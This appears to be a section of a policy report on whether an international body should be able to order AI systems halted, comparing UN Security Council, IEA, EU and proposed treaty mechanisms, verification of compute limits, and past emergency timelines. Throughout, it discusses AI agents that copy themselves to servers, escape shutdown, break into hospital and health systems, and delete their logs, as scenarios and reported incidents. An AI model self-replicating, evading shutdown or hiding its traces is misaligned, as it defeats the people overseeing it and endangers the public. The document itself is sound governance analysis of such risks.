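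In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) like the "Off Switch" proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused and nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. An order that bound everyone would remove the fear of falling behind as a reason to refuse a halt.

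Supporters of binding orders also argue that a halt may be impossible if it comes too late. A country that ignores WHO's advice in an epidemic can change its mind a month later, though people will have died in the meantime. A government that lets an AI system copy itself to thousands of servers may be unable to shut it down later. A mistaken halt also does damage, especially if hospitals or banks use the model, but the company can restart the model. Supporters think this difference justifies overruling a developer who may turn out to have been right.

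The main question is how often such a case would arise. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposal calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, and Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. The argument for an emergency power requires only that some harms become irreversible within days and that some developers misjudge them. Both are plausible, but no incident so far has shown them together.

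### Security Council orders

The UN Security Council can already give binding orders to nearly every government in nearly any kind of emergency. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then demand provisional measures, order steps short of force, or authorise force. The steps short of force include interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", so the Council could order every UN member to cut its networks off from a particular data centre. Members have a legal duty to carry out such decisions, which override their other treaty obligations. The Charter's protection for domestic affairs does not apply to Chapter VII measures.

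The UN Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", and the Security Council has read the phrase broadly. In September 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was such a threat, although it then called on states to help without ordering them to. An AI system attacking hospitals in several countries could easily qualify.

A Security Council decision needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can block it by voting against it, though not by abstaining. The Council can act very fast when the permanent members agree. It demanded Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait on the day of the invasion in August 1990 and imposed a trade embargo four days later. But it did not adopt its first resolution on COVID-19 until 1 July 2020, largely because the United States and China quarrelled over whether to mention WHO. If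 an American or Chinese AI company caused an emergency, the Council would probably be slow to act, as it was in 2020.

The Council has also ordered a government to stop developing a technology. In December 2006 it required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, including research on it. Conditions were unusually good, since the vote was unanimous, inspectors were already visiting the country and the main sites were known. Iran kept enriching through years of sanctions and accepted limits only in a negotiated deal in 2015.

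### Oil sharing unless a large majority objects

In the Security Council, governments that want action have to collect the votes for it. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, sixteen oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) with a treaty under which emergency measures start unless enough members vote to stop them.

Emergency measures apply when the members as a group lose, or can reasonably expect to lose, at least 7% of the oil they normally consume. Each member must then cut its consumption by 7%, and members with more than their entitlement must supply those with less. When the loss reaches 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. Under a separate rule, a single country can claim help when its own losses pass 7%.

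Officials, not ministers, start the process:

1. The agency's secretariat finds that the threshold has been reached or soon will be, and reports this to the members.
2. A committee of member governments meets within 48 hours to check the data, and reports within another 48.
3. The Governing Board, which also represents the members, meets within 48 hours of that report.
4. The measures stand confirmed unless the Board votes against them, or changes them, within a further 48 hours.
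5. Members carry them out within 15 days.

Blocking the measures takes a special majority of roughly three-quarters of the member countries, together holding at least 60% of the votes. Votes depend partly on how much oil a country uses, but even the United States cannot block the measures alone.

In the agency's first fifty years, its members never activated the oil-sharing system. They came closest in 1979, when the Iranian revolution cut oil supplies. Sweden said its losses had passed the threshold and asked for help, but the agency did not start the system. Members' combined loss stayed below the 7% threshold, yet oil prices more than doubled. The founders had based the trigger on physical shortage, but much of the damage came from panic buying, which the trigger did not measure.

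Members have relied on looser joint releases of oil from their emergency stocks. The agency's head consults them, they agree on a total, and each contributes a share in the way that suits it. They did this during the Gulf War in 1991, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, during the Libyan civil war in 2011 and twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2005 the agency announced a release of 60 million barrels four days after the hurricane struck. In March 2026, when war in the Middle East had stopped most tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, members agreed unanimously to release 400 million barrels, more than twice the two 2022 releases combined.

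An AI treaty could copy the voting rule. If a technical secretariat found copies of an escaped model running on unauthorised servers in three countries, an order to shut them down would take effect unless most members voted against it within hours. The developer's home country would then need allies to block it. Setting a numerical trigger would be difficult because AI danger, unlike oil, has no agreed unit. The IEA's record also suggests that governments which have agreed to an automatic rule may prefer to decide for themselves when the time comes. Its joint releases have worked well because every contributor wants lower oil prices, whereas a developer's home country may not want the halt.

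### Emergency orders in the European Union

The European Union's emergency powers go further than those of ordinary international organisations, because EU law can bind companies directly and courts enforce it. The strongest example is in finance, where three EU authorities oversee banks, insurers and securities markets, normally through national supervisors. In a crisis, the European Commission, the EU's systemic risk board or any of the three authorities can ask the Council of the EU, where member governments vote, to declare an emergency. No single government can veto the declaration, which expires after a month unless the Council renews it.

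After the declaration, an authority may order national supervisors to take specific steps under existing financial law. If a supervisor does not comply, the authority can in some cases order a bank directly to act or stop a practice. A government that thinks an order affects its public finances can suspend it by objecting within three working days, and the Council then decides whether to cancel it. This design separates the politicians who declare the emergency from the specialists who give the orders. It has little track record, since the Council did not declare an emergency even in March 2020, when markets fell sharply around the world.

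The crisis mechanism in the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. A crisis exists when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health. A board of national regulators must first recommend action, by simple majority and within 48 hours of its chair's request. The European Commission can then require a company to assess whether its service is making the threat worse, take effective measures, and report back. The company chooses the measures, and the order lasts at most three months, extendable once by up to three more. This power is better suited to a flood of false messages during a disaster than to an AI model that has to be switched off.

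The Commission's power over AI models is more direct. Under the AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It does not need a vote of member governments to do so. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger, and the Commission can run its own tests on the model. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2026.

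The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act are less useful in an emergency than they sound. The Act sets no crisis timetable, and it does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission can't stop a dangerous training run. It also can't make an American company switch off a model outside Europe, although the threat of losing the European market would be strong. A recall does little about copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

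### What the AI proposals would allow

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed AI proposal with a power to halt. They call it an example to build on and concede that governments currently lack the political will for it. Their draft prohibits any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in training a model. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as many. Before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP, companies would have to report it and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

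Most of this agreement is a permanent ban, which isn't emergency authority in the strict sense, but three provisions come closer. A Coalition Technical Body could order a pause in a training run, or in a whole class of runs, when monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Its Director-General could immediately tighten the limits on training, groups of chips or research if waiting posed a security risk. The tighter limits would last thirty days unless the members of the Executive Council approved an extension. Any country in the agreement could take "Protective Actions", up to military strikes, against a state or other actor that was building superintelligence or was about to.

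The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Its own decisions would require both to agree, and either could veto a decision of the Technical Body. Each government could prevent a large run from starting, because its inspectors would have to approve it, but each could also veto an order to pause one of its own companies' runs. The draft's controls would therefore be much weaker once something went wrong than before training began.

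A pause order would also do little about a model that is already trained. Scher and colleagues explain that controls on running models would have to be more invasive, and they want a halt early enough to make such controls unnecessary. The order would not stop an agent that had already escaped.

Other proposals set different thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. It sets the threshold at 10^21 operations, which member states would review in Geneva at least once a year. Annual meetings would let them adjust the ban but would be too infrequent for responding to an emergency.

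Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed such proposals and found thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Their own proposed treaty uses a threshold only to decide which developers need close oversight. For developers above the threshold, auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The present network has no power over anyone, so this would be a large step.

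An audit is a better trigger for an emergency order than the amount of computing, because it examines what the model can do. But it depends on tests that experts do not fully trust. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot provide "confident assurances that a particular system is 'safe'". They also report a warning from the researcher Righetti that tests can overstate danger, because a model that answers difficult biology questions may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti recommends tests that would clearly persuade policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to prove that their systems are safe. An emergency body could combine the two ideas by requiring strong evidence of danger to stop a model,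 then requiring the developer to show that it was safe to resume.

The World Internet Conference proposed a power of joint suspension in its November 2025 report. Countries that identify a potentially catastrophic or strategic risk would quickly suspend the hazardous research, restrict financial flows and the spread of the technology, or stop dangerous deployments. Restricting financial flows is a useful addition because banks can do it without the developer's help. But the passage proposing this mechanism does not name a decision-maker or a voting rule, and the precedent it cites, WHO's Emergency Committee, only advises. The report separately proposes a UN platform with "necessary implementation and oversight authority", where treaties would gradually create obligations for states. That platform might eventually decide on suspensions, and governments would presumably carry them out.

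Of the older proposals that Maas and Villalobos collected in *International AI Institutions*, Nindler's allows the most force. An enforcement agency would draw up safety rules for AI research under a treaty, and in extreme cases the Security Council could use its Chapter VII powers to back it up with military action. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants to require an international agency's approval for every deployment and every training run above a certain size. A halt would then need no emergency decision, because work could not start without permission. Turchin and colleagues thought effective control would require the equivalent of a world government for containing AI.

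| Proposal | Who decides, and how | Trigger | Who carries out the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | Worrying capabilities or behaviour in a training run | The government where the run takes place; other members may use force against forbidden development |
| Scholefield and colleagues | The network of AI safety institutes | Unacceptable risks found in audits | The developer, under the institutes' oversight |
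| World Internet Conference | Countries jointly, with no voting rule in the proposal | A potential catastrophic or strategic risk | Governments together |
| Wilson | A body of experts | "Reasonable grounds for concern" about a line of research | Member states, through their own laws |
| Chowdhury | An independent body with expert advisers | A need to protect the public good | The company |
| Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy | A global watchdog agency | An unlawful attempt to build human-level AI | The agency itself |
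| Nindler | An enforcement agency, with the Security Council behind it | A breach of the treaty's safety rules | The agency, and in extreme cases armed forces |

The voting column has little in it because most of these proposals, at least as Maas and Villalobos summarise the older ones, focus on the body's powers. The exception is Gutierrez's initiative, in which a forum of states would decide by supermajority, but the initiative's alerts about dangerous systems would not be orders to halt.

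### Vetoes by the countries that host developers

The power to order a halt matters most in the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Both can already veto Security Council resolutions, and neither is likely to join a new body that could overrule it. The United States met a similar obstacle in 1946, when it proposed the Baruch Plan for an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities. Under the plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto, and the plan failed. Dewey has suggested a similar monopoly over hazardous AI development but concedes that it may be politically impossible.

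Scher and colleagues reply that a workable agreement has to reflect who holds power. They would let both governments keep a veto because an agreement would be useless if either stayed out, and they expect both to want a halt once their leaders understand the danger. This is reasonable for a general ban negotiated over months, but in an emergency one of the two governments will have a particular company, and perhaps a military advantage, to protect.

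Changing what happens when the two governments disagree would help more than abolishing the veto. A pause order could stand for thirty days unless both voted to lift it, much as oil sharing goes ahead unless a large majority objects. The host government could not cancel the order alone, nor could its rival extend it indefinitely. The rival might still use the month to hold back a harmless project, so the body would need to show its evidence. It is doubtful that Washington or Beijing would accept even this.

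### Carrying out the order

A national government would still have to enforce any international order to halt. For the United States, signing a treaty that allows such orders would therefore change little in an emergency until Congress gave officials a quick legal way to force a shutdown.

Scher and colleagues propose escalating pressure on governments that refuse to comply, from diplomacy and sanctions to sabotage and air strikes. Sanctions come first except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", so a country could go straight to force in the cases that concern an emergency body. The attacking country would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and stop when the threat was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

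That review would be weak against the countries most able to attack. The Council's decisions need consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The legal basis is also shaky. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. That right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The draft opens with an admission that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

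Scher and colleagues reply that states already do this. They cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that written conditions would make such attacks less open to abuse and would deter violations by making the consequences clear. The first point has some force, but both examples involve a country much weaker than its attackers. A strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers, and a threat that nobody would carry out deters very little. Against those two countries, restricting chip supplies and access to foreign markets would be a more believable threat, though both measures work slowly.

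### Checking that work has stopped

Each government would also want proof that the other had obeyed the halt. If the US government ordered an American company to stop training but suspected that a Chinese company was secretly continuing, it would soon let the American company resume. Scher (2025) acknowledges how hard verification is in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty.

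The reply is fairly strong for large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips that are expensive and come from a few manufacturers. The MIRI draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and can perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Running nonstop, they would take two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 operations, which gives inspectors and intelligence agencies a long time to notice. They would reach the lower level, at which a run needs approval, in about a week.

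A government that suspected a hidden run could request a challenge inspection, which the Executive Council would have to approve unanimously. The country concerned would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in, while other inspectors watched the site and searched vehicles leaving it. But a host on the Council could block the inspection by withholding its consent. The United States and China would therefore rely mainly on their own intelligence services to check each other, as the draft itself states.

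The thresholds would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could reach it without approval. Their draft therefore bans research that makes training more efficient. The ban makes the agreement far more intrusive, since officials would have to interview scientists and keep track of where they work.

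None of this exists yet, and governments would first have to locate the chips already in data centres around the world. Maas and Villalobos repeat a warning from the history of nuclear inspection that such powers can take decades to obtain. The IAEA opened in 1957 but received its strongest inspection powers only in 1997. MIRI proposes building the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and trust-building measures that governments might accept now.

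A running model is much harder to check than a training run, because its weights fit on a few storage drives that someone could copy before inspectors arrived. A company could switch off its public service within the hour but keep using the model internally, and from outside it would look as if the model had been shut down.

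## The case against a new international emergency authority

Each added power makes an international body harder to create, and even if governments agreed to orders to stop running a model, they would struggle to verify compliance. Some people conclude that governments shouldn't set up a new emergency authority at all, but their reasons differ. Some think governments already have the powers they need but have failed to plan. Others think any response would come too late, so the effort should go into prevention. Still others expect governments to refuse, and think that asking for the power would use up the goodwill needed for smaller agreements.

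### Planning with the law that exists

Jon Truby, a law scholar at the National University of Singapore, argues for planning in his TIME article *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*. He imagines card payments failing and ambulances going to the wrong address, with nobody sure at first that AI is involved. Engineers know how to patch servers and restore networks, but in his view governments lack a plan for keeping public trust and diplomatic contact while the engineers work.

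Truby wants governments to start by agreeing on what counts as an AI emergency. He defines it as an exceptional event, caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI, that threatens serious harm in more than one country and is too much for any of them to handle alone. Governments could act on a credible suspicion that AI was involved. They would name a coordinator who could convene them quickly, and agree on authenticated ways to communicate by radio when they can't trust the internet. They would also list containment measures in advance, such as slowing high-risk AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control. At home, each government would name an office that answers at any hour, check whether its emergency powers cover AI infrastructure, and rehearse its response.

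Some international emergency arrangements already exist for other hazards. Truby mentions agreements on emergency telecommunications. The main one, the Tampere Convention of 1998, relaxes licensing and customs rules so that relief workers can bring satellite equipment into a disaster area.

One legal argument against a new authority is that existing international law already covers AI emergencies. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, and it relied on general principles, not on a treaty. By the same reasoning, a government that knows an AI agent on its territory is attacking a foreign hospital arguably already has a duty to warn the victim and try to stop the attack. The UN's International Law Commission included a similar duty in its 2001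 draft articles on preventing harm across borders, under which a state must notify other states at risk from an emergency without delay and by the fastest means it has. *International AI Institutions* describes a school of thought that holds that broad, technology-neutral rules already cover AI.

The Albanian case also shows that such a duty achieves little without an organisation behind it. The court ruled more than two years after the explosions, and Albania settled the compensation only in the 1990s. The Commission's articles never became a treaty, and they cover harm through physical consequences, which fits a reactor better than a program that deletes hospital records. The tools that do have organisations behind them work only for their own hazards, so WHO can't declare an emergency because a model has escaped.

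Truby's own plan also gives international bodies a larger role than his slogan suggests. He rejects a "new global super agency", but he wants the UN to house the system, with a named coordinator and agreed triggers. A coordinator who decides that a trigger has been met and then calls governments together would do much of what WHO's Director-General does. His second TIME article goes further. According to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, it calls for a UN-backed framework with shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication and containment. Truby disagrees with people who want a declaring body mostly about whether to found a new organisation. That matters because new organisations are slow and expensive, but his coordinator would still need some power that nobody holds today.

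### China's emergency system

China offers the best evidence that a government can prepare for AI emergencies without inventing a new system. Its Emergency Response Law already covered natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. In February 2025 the country's new national emergency plan placed AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang and colleagues report. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued guidelines that apply the law's four phases to generative AI:

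1. Prevention and preparedness. Companies make their plans before anything goes wrong. Separate rules from 2023 already require providers of public services that can influence opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment.
2. Monitoring and early warning. The guidelines recommend automated tools that watch what users ask a model and what it answers, in real time.
3. Response and rescue. The company acts quickly to contain the incident.
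4. Recovery and reconstruction. The company reviews how well its response worked.

The guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including cyberattacks that use AI and tampering with a model. Chinese officials have used this approach for two decades, so they don't have to learn a new procedure during a crisis.

The system is weaker on the emergencies that worry people most. The TC260 guidelines are advice to companies, and Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to specific precautions if its model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. Some Chinese companies already test for such abilities. DeepSeek has reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, but it did not publish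 the results, so foreign governments cannot use them to judge the danger.

China's law also relies on a hierarchy of governments that no arrangement between countries can copy. A county government handles an emergency within its borders. If the emergency spreads to a second county, the government above both counties takes charge, or the governments above each county act together. If an AI emergency spread from China to the United States, no government above both countries could take charge.

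### What American officials can use

American arrangements are more scattered. In 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary reviews of new models before release. California requires developers to report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give them 72 hours to report. In April 2026, The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* objected that the two state laws provide for routine oversight and that nobody had proposed legislation for a crisis.

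That had changed by November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three proposals in California and Congress on 23 November, none of them law. According to UA.News, the California proposal would let state officials halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The company would have to obey at once and could challenge the order in court afterwards. The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion column, proposes something closer to Truby's planning. A council on AI risks would send a weekly assessment to one senior White House official, who could order more tests or convene an emergency response.

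The US government has nevertheless shown that it can get a model switched off without a shutdown law. After Anthropic released Fable 5, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from it, and Anthropic had to disable both Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States, so a company that can't check every user's citizenship has little choice but to switch the model off for everyone.

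This supports the planning argument more strongly than anything in Truby's article, because an existing law has already done what new bills propose. But the law worked because Anthropic obeyed and still controlled the model. Officials facing an agent that had copied itself to rented servers would have only the powers examined by Colgan and colleagues, who found no lawful way to cut off the agent's electricity quickly.

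### Countries that can't switch anything off

A government that hosts an AI developer can build emergency plans around it, but most governments can't. In early September 2026, members of Britain's House of Lords called for emergency powers that would include an AI "kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea within days, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or foreign companies developed others like it (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

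Britain has one of the leading AI security institutes and is home to Google DeepMind. If its ministers think national powers are of little use, a government with no frontier developer and no institute can expect even less from them. Such a government could follow Truby's advice fully and staff a contact point day and night, but it would still depend on someone abroad deciding to call. Even Australia, which has capable cyber agencies, learned late that an OpenAI agent had entered its health data portal.

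The British objection is slightly weaker than it sounds. Blocking a model domestically can't end the emergency, but it can protect British hospitals even if the model keeps running elsewhere, and it might allow time to install a patch.

National responses can also interfere with one another, even when each government uses its legal powers sensibly. Suppose an agent is running in data centres in Ireland and Singapore. Singapore's investigators leave it running for a day to trace the passwords it has stolen. Irish officials, who don't know this, shut their copy down, and the agent starts deleting its logs in Singapore. The Fable 5 episode had a similar flaw for foreign customers, because a decision in Washington about American security removed a service in other countries. If a hospital abroad had depended on that model, the measure would have caused a small emergency there.

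Truby sees this danger, which is why he wants the UN involved. But contact points don't settle such conflicts by themselves. Officials in Dublin and Singapore would have to agree in advance to call each other before acting, and agree on who decides if they still disagree.

### Prevention before response

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos raise a more basic objection to emergency bodies. They write that once developers have deployed a dangerous AI system, countermeasures might be very difficult to coordinate or "far too slow" to stop a system that is working against its makers' intentions.

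Existing international emergency procedures can take days. Under the International Health Regulations, five days can pass between an urgent local report and the WHO Director-General asking outside experts whether there is an emergency. The International Energy Agency's oil-sharing procedure allows about eight days of meetings before measures are confirmed. The WannaCry worm, crude by today's standards, spread around the world in an afternoon.

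Prevention also gives officials easier targets. A large training run takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that inspectors can visit, whereas an escaped model may be running anywhere. An emergency body might also do harm if governments approved riskier systems because they believed it was ready to contain an accident. There is no evidence on this for AI, but people raise the same worry about bank bailouts.

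Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, draws the most radical conclusion, that governments should ban superintelligence. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges them to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (Miotti) argues that slowing development, as the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have suggested, would do nothing about the risk of extinction. ControlAI wants national bans backed by international agreements, and has shared a draft bill with members of the US Congress from both parties. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

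If Miotti is right that superintelligence would probably escape any control, an emergency body for it would be close to useless, because the damage would be done before the body could respond. But most emergencies that an international body might face would not involve superintelligence. Miotti's bill would ban superintelligence but leave alone other AI development, which he says is vital for defence, science and the economy. He cites the agents that broke into Hugging Face as a warning, but they were not superintelligent, so the ban would not obviously have stopped them. Nor would it prevent a terrorist from misusing an existing model or a faulty update from disabling thousands of businesses.

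Emergencies also vary a good deal in speed. In the scenario Colgan and colleagues imagined, a rogue agent worked for several weeks before anyone understood what it was doing, so a five-day procedure would have been slow but still useful. The objection about speed is strong for emergencies that unfold in minutes, but there it applies equally to national responses, which also need someone to notice and decide.

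Zhang and colleagues compare their work to building codes that require fire-resistant construction, rather than to fire escapes. The comparison is a good one, and building codes generally require fire escapes too. A ban would also need an emergency procedure in case inspectors found a hidden training run, which is why Scher and colleagues put thirty-day emergency limits into their draft treaty. The arguments for prevention do establish that it should take priority. A government with twenty qualified people should probably have most of them test models before release and keep a few on a duty desk for emergencies.

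### The UN's Emergency Platform

The argument that governments would refuse to create such an authority rests on recent history. In September 2021, after the UN's uneven response to COVID-19, Secretary-General António Guterres suggested an Emergency Platform for global crises. His March 2023 policy brief proposed that the General Assembly give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene the platform automatically in a "complex global shock", an event that severely disrupted life for much of the world's population and spread across sectors. His examples included pandemics, accidents with biological agents, and large-scale disruption in cyberspace, so a serious AI emergency would probably have qualified.

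The platform would have been only a procedure for bringing governments, international organisations, companies and others together for a limited period, with no permanent staff and no power to give orders. The Secretary-General would have decided when to start it after consulting, among others, the president of the General Assembly and the national authorities concerned. Guterres could already convene people informally. In March 2022, within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, he set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance. The standing authority would mainly have spared him from improvising each time.

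The Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, did not give the UN new emergency authority. It recognises that complex global shocks need a coordinated response and affirms the Secretary-General's role in bringing governments together. Governments asked him to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within his existing authority and in consultation with them. Russia still objected on sovereignty grounds and proposed a late amendment against UN interference in countries' domestic affairs, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it.

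Three years of diplomacy had ended roughly where they began. Governments that wouldn't let the Secretary-General call a meeting automatically are unlikely to let an AI agency halt a training run. Maas and Villalobos also describe wider trends, with states increasingly extending existing institutions instead of founding new ones and the United States moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

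The Global Digital Compact, an agreement annexed to the Pact, called for an independent scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, and the General Assembly set up both in August 2025. Dhar, in *The U.N.'s AI Turning Point*, celebrated this as 193 countries choosing to act together. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is a meeting, so neither has any role in an emergency. Still, both came out of the same negotiations that dropped the Emergency Platform. The failed request evidently left some goodwill, which weakens the claim that asking for too much does great harm.

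### American objections to international limits

That unity had broken by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration had also rejected the amended health regulations, under which WHO can only advise.

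Washington seems to object mainly to limits that other governments or UN officials would write or trigger, rather than to all cooperation. In September 2026 the administration agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, which Kratsios accepted on the condition that it did not turn into global governance. The administration was also willing to restrict an American company's model when it thought national security required it.

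Opinion in Washington isn't uniform either. Miotti reports that Vice President Vance told AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill to ban superintelligence and seek an international ban. Neither the remark nor the bill changes what the administration will sign. Before the September summit, the columnist Thomas Friedman wrote in *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI* that it would take a miracle for two governments with so little trust to agree on deep collaboration, and the channel they announced falls well short of that.

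This is a serious obstacle to binding orders, a fairly serious one to declarations, and a much smaller one to notification, since the United States has accepted a version of notification with its main rival. It is an even bigger obstacle to the alternative of prevention, because a government that won't let the UN appoint a panel of scientists is unlikely to accept a worldwide ban with inspectors in its data centres. If political impossibility is a reason to reject an emergency body, it is also a reason to reject Miotti's treaty, at least for now.

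Supporters of an international agency reply that it does not need to wait for the United States. Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, written during the UN's AI meetings in Geneva in July, that AI is too important to leave to a handful of companies or a few powerful states. They propose that committed governments, scientific institutions and companies begin without a universal treaty, since waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis". The new agency would be a trusted forum for sharing information about frontier risks.

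A coalition without the United States would have no authority over most of the leading developers, but its members could still benefit from comparing security logs. If an AI agent broke into one ministry in Nairobi and another in Canberra, each government might see an ordinary intrusion, while officials who compared the logs could notice the same stolen passwords and the same pattern of commands. Sharing logs would take little political capital and would not require permission from the country where the agent came from. However, it would not reveal an incident that has so far left traces only inside the developer's own systems.

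## Whether warnings arrive in time

Before an emergency body can act, someone has to detect the event, work out what caused it (attribution), report it, and decide whether it is serious enough to need a response. In past emergencies, delays occurred at different stages of this process, while in the AI incidents of 2026 they occurred mostly at the early stages.

### Ebola, COVID-19 and Fukushima

| | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 | Fukushima |
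| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First known event | Late December 2013 | Early December 2019 | 11 March 2011, 14:46 (earthquake) |
| National or local alert | 13 March 2014 | 30 December 2019 | 11 March, 16:45 |
| International body aware | By 23 March 2014 | 31 December 2019 | 11 March |
| Emergency declared | 8 August 2014, by WHO | 30 January 2020, by WHO | 11 March, 19:03, by Japan |
| From awareness to declaration | 138 days | 30 days | Hours |

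The first known patient in the West African Ebola epidemic, a small boy in a Guinean village, died in late December 2013. On 24 January, a local health worker reported a cluster of deaths, but investigators took the disease for cholera. Guinea's health ministry issued an alert on 13 March, a French laboratory identified Ebola about a week later, and WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March.

WHO then took longer to declare an emergency than Guinea had taken to find the disease. By the time it did so, on 8 August, Ebola had reached four countries and killed more than 900 people. WHO did not lack information, since the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had said in June that the epidemic was out of control. Internal emails published by the Associated Press in 2015 show that WHO officials discussed a declaration in early June and worried about angering the affected countries and harming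 their economies. An outside panel that reviewed WHO's performance that year found the delay unjustifiable.

WHO first learned of COVID-19 on 31 December 2019, when its office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission, rather than from the Chinese government. It asked the government for details on 1 January and got them on 3 January, somewhat later than the 24 hours that the health regulations allow. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether the outbreak was an emergency, so the Director-General did not declare one. Some members wanted an intermediate level of alert, which the regulations did not offer. The Committee met again a week later and backed a declaration. By then, confirmed cases had risen from fewer than 600 to more than 7,800. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met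 the criteria by the first meeting.

The formal steps were quick at Fukushima. The tsunami struck about 50 minutes after the earthquake, the operator reported emergency conditions at 16:45, and Japan's prime minister declared a nuclear emergency just over two hours later. The IAEA was in contact with Japanese officials the same day. After the Chernobyl accident, neighbouring countries had waited two days for information and then had to ask for it.

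The information that followed was slower and less detailed. The IAEA could publish what Japanese officials confirmed, such as the condition of each reactor, radiation readings and evacuation orders. It had no mandate to publish its own forecast of the accident's course, and it could not overrule Japan's severity rating. That rating began at 4, rose to 5 on 18 March and reached 7 only on 12 April. Yukiya Amano, the agency's head, flew to Tokyo in the first week to ask for faster and more detailed information. On 21 March he told its governing board that the IAEA was not a "nuclear safety watchdog" and that safety was the responsibility of its member states.

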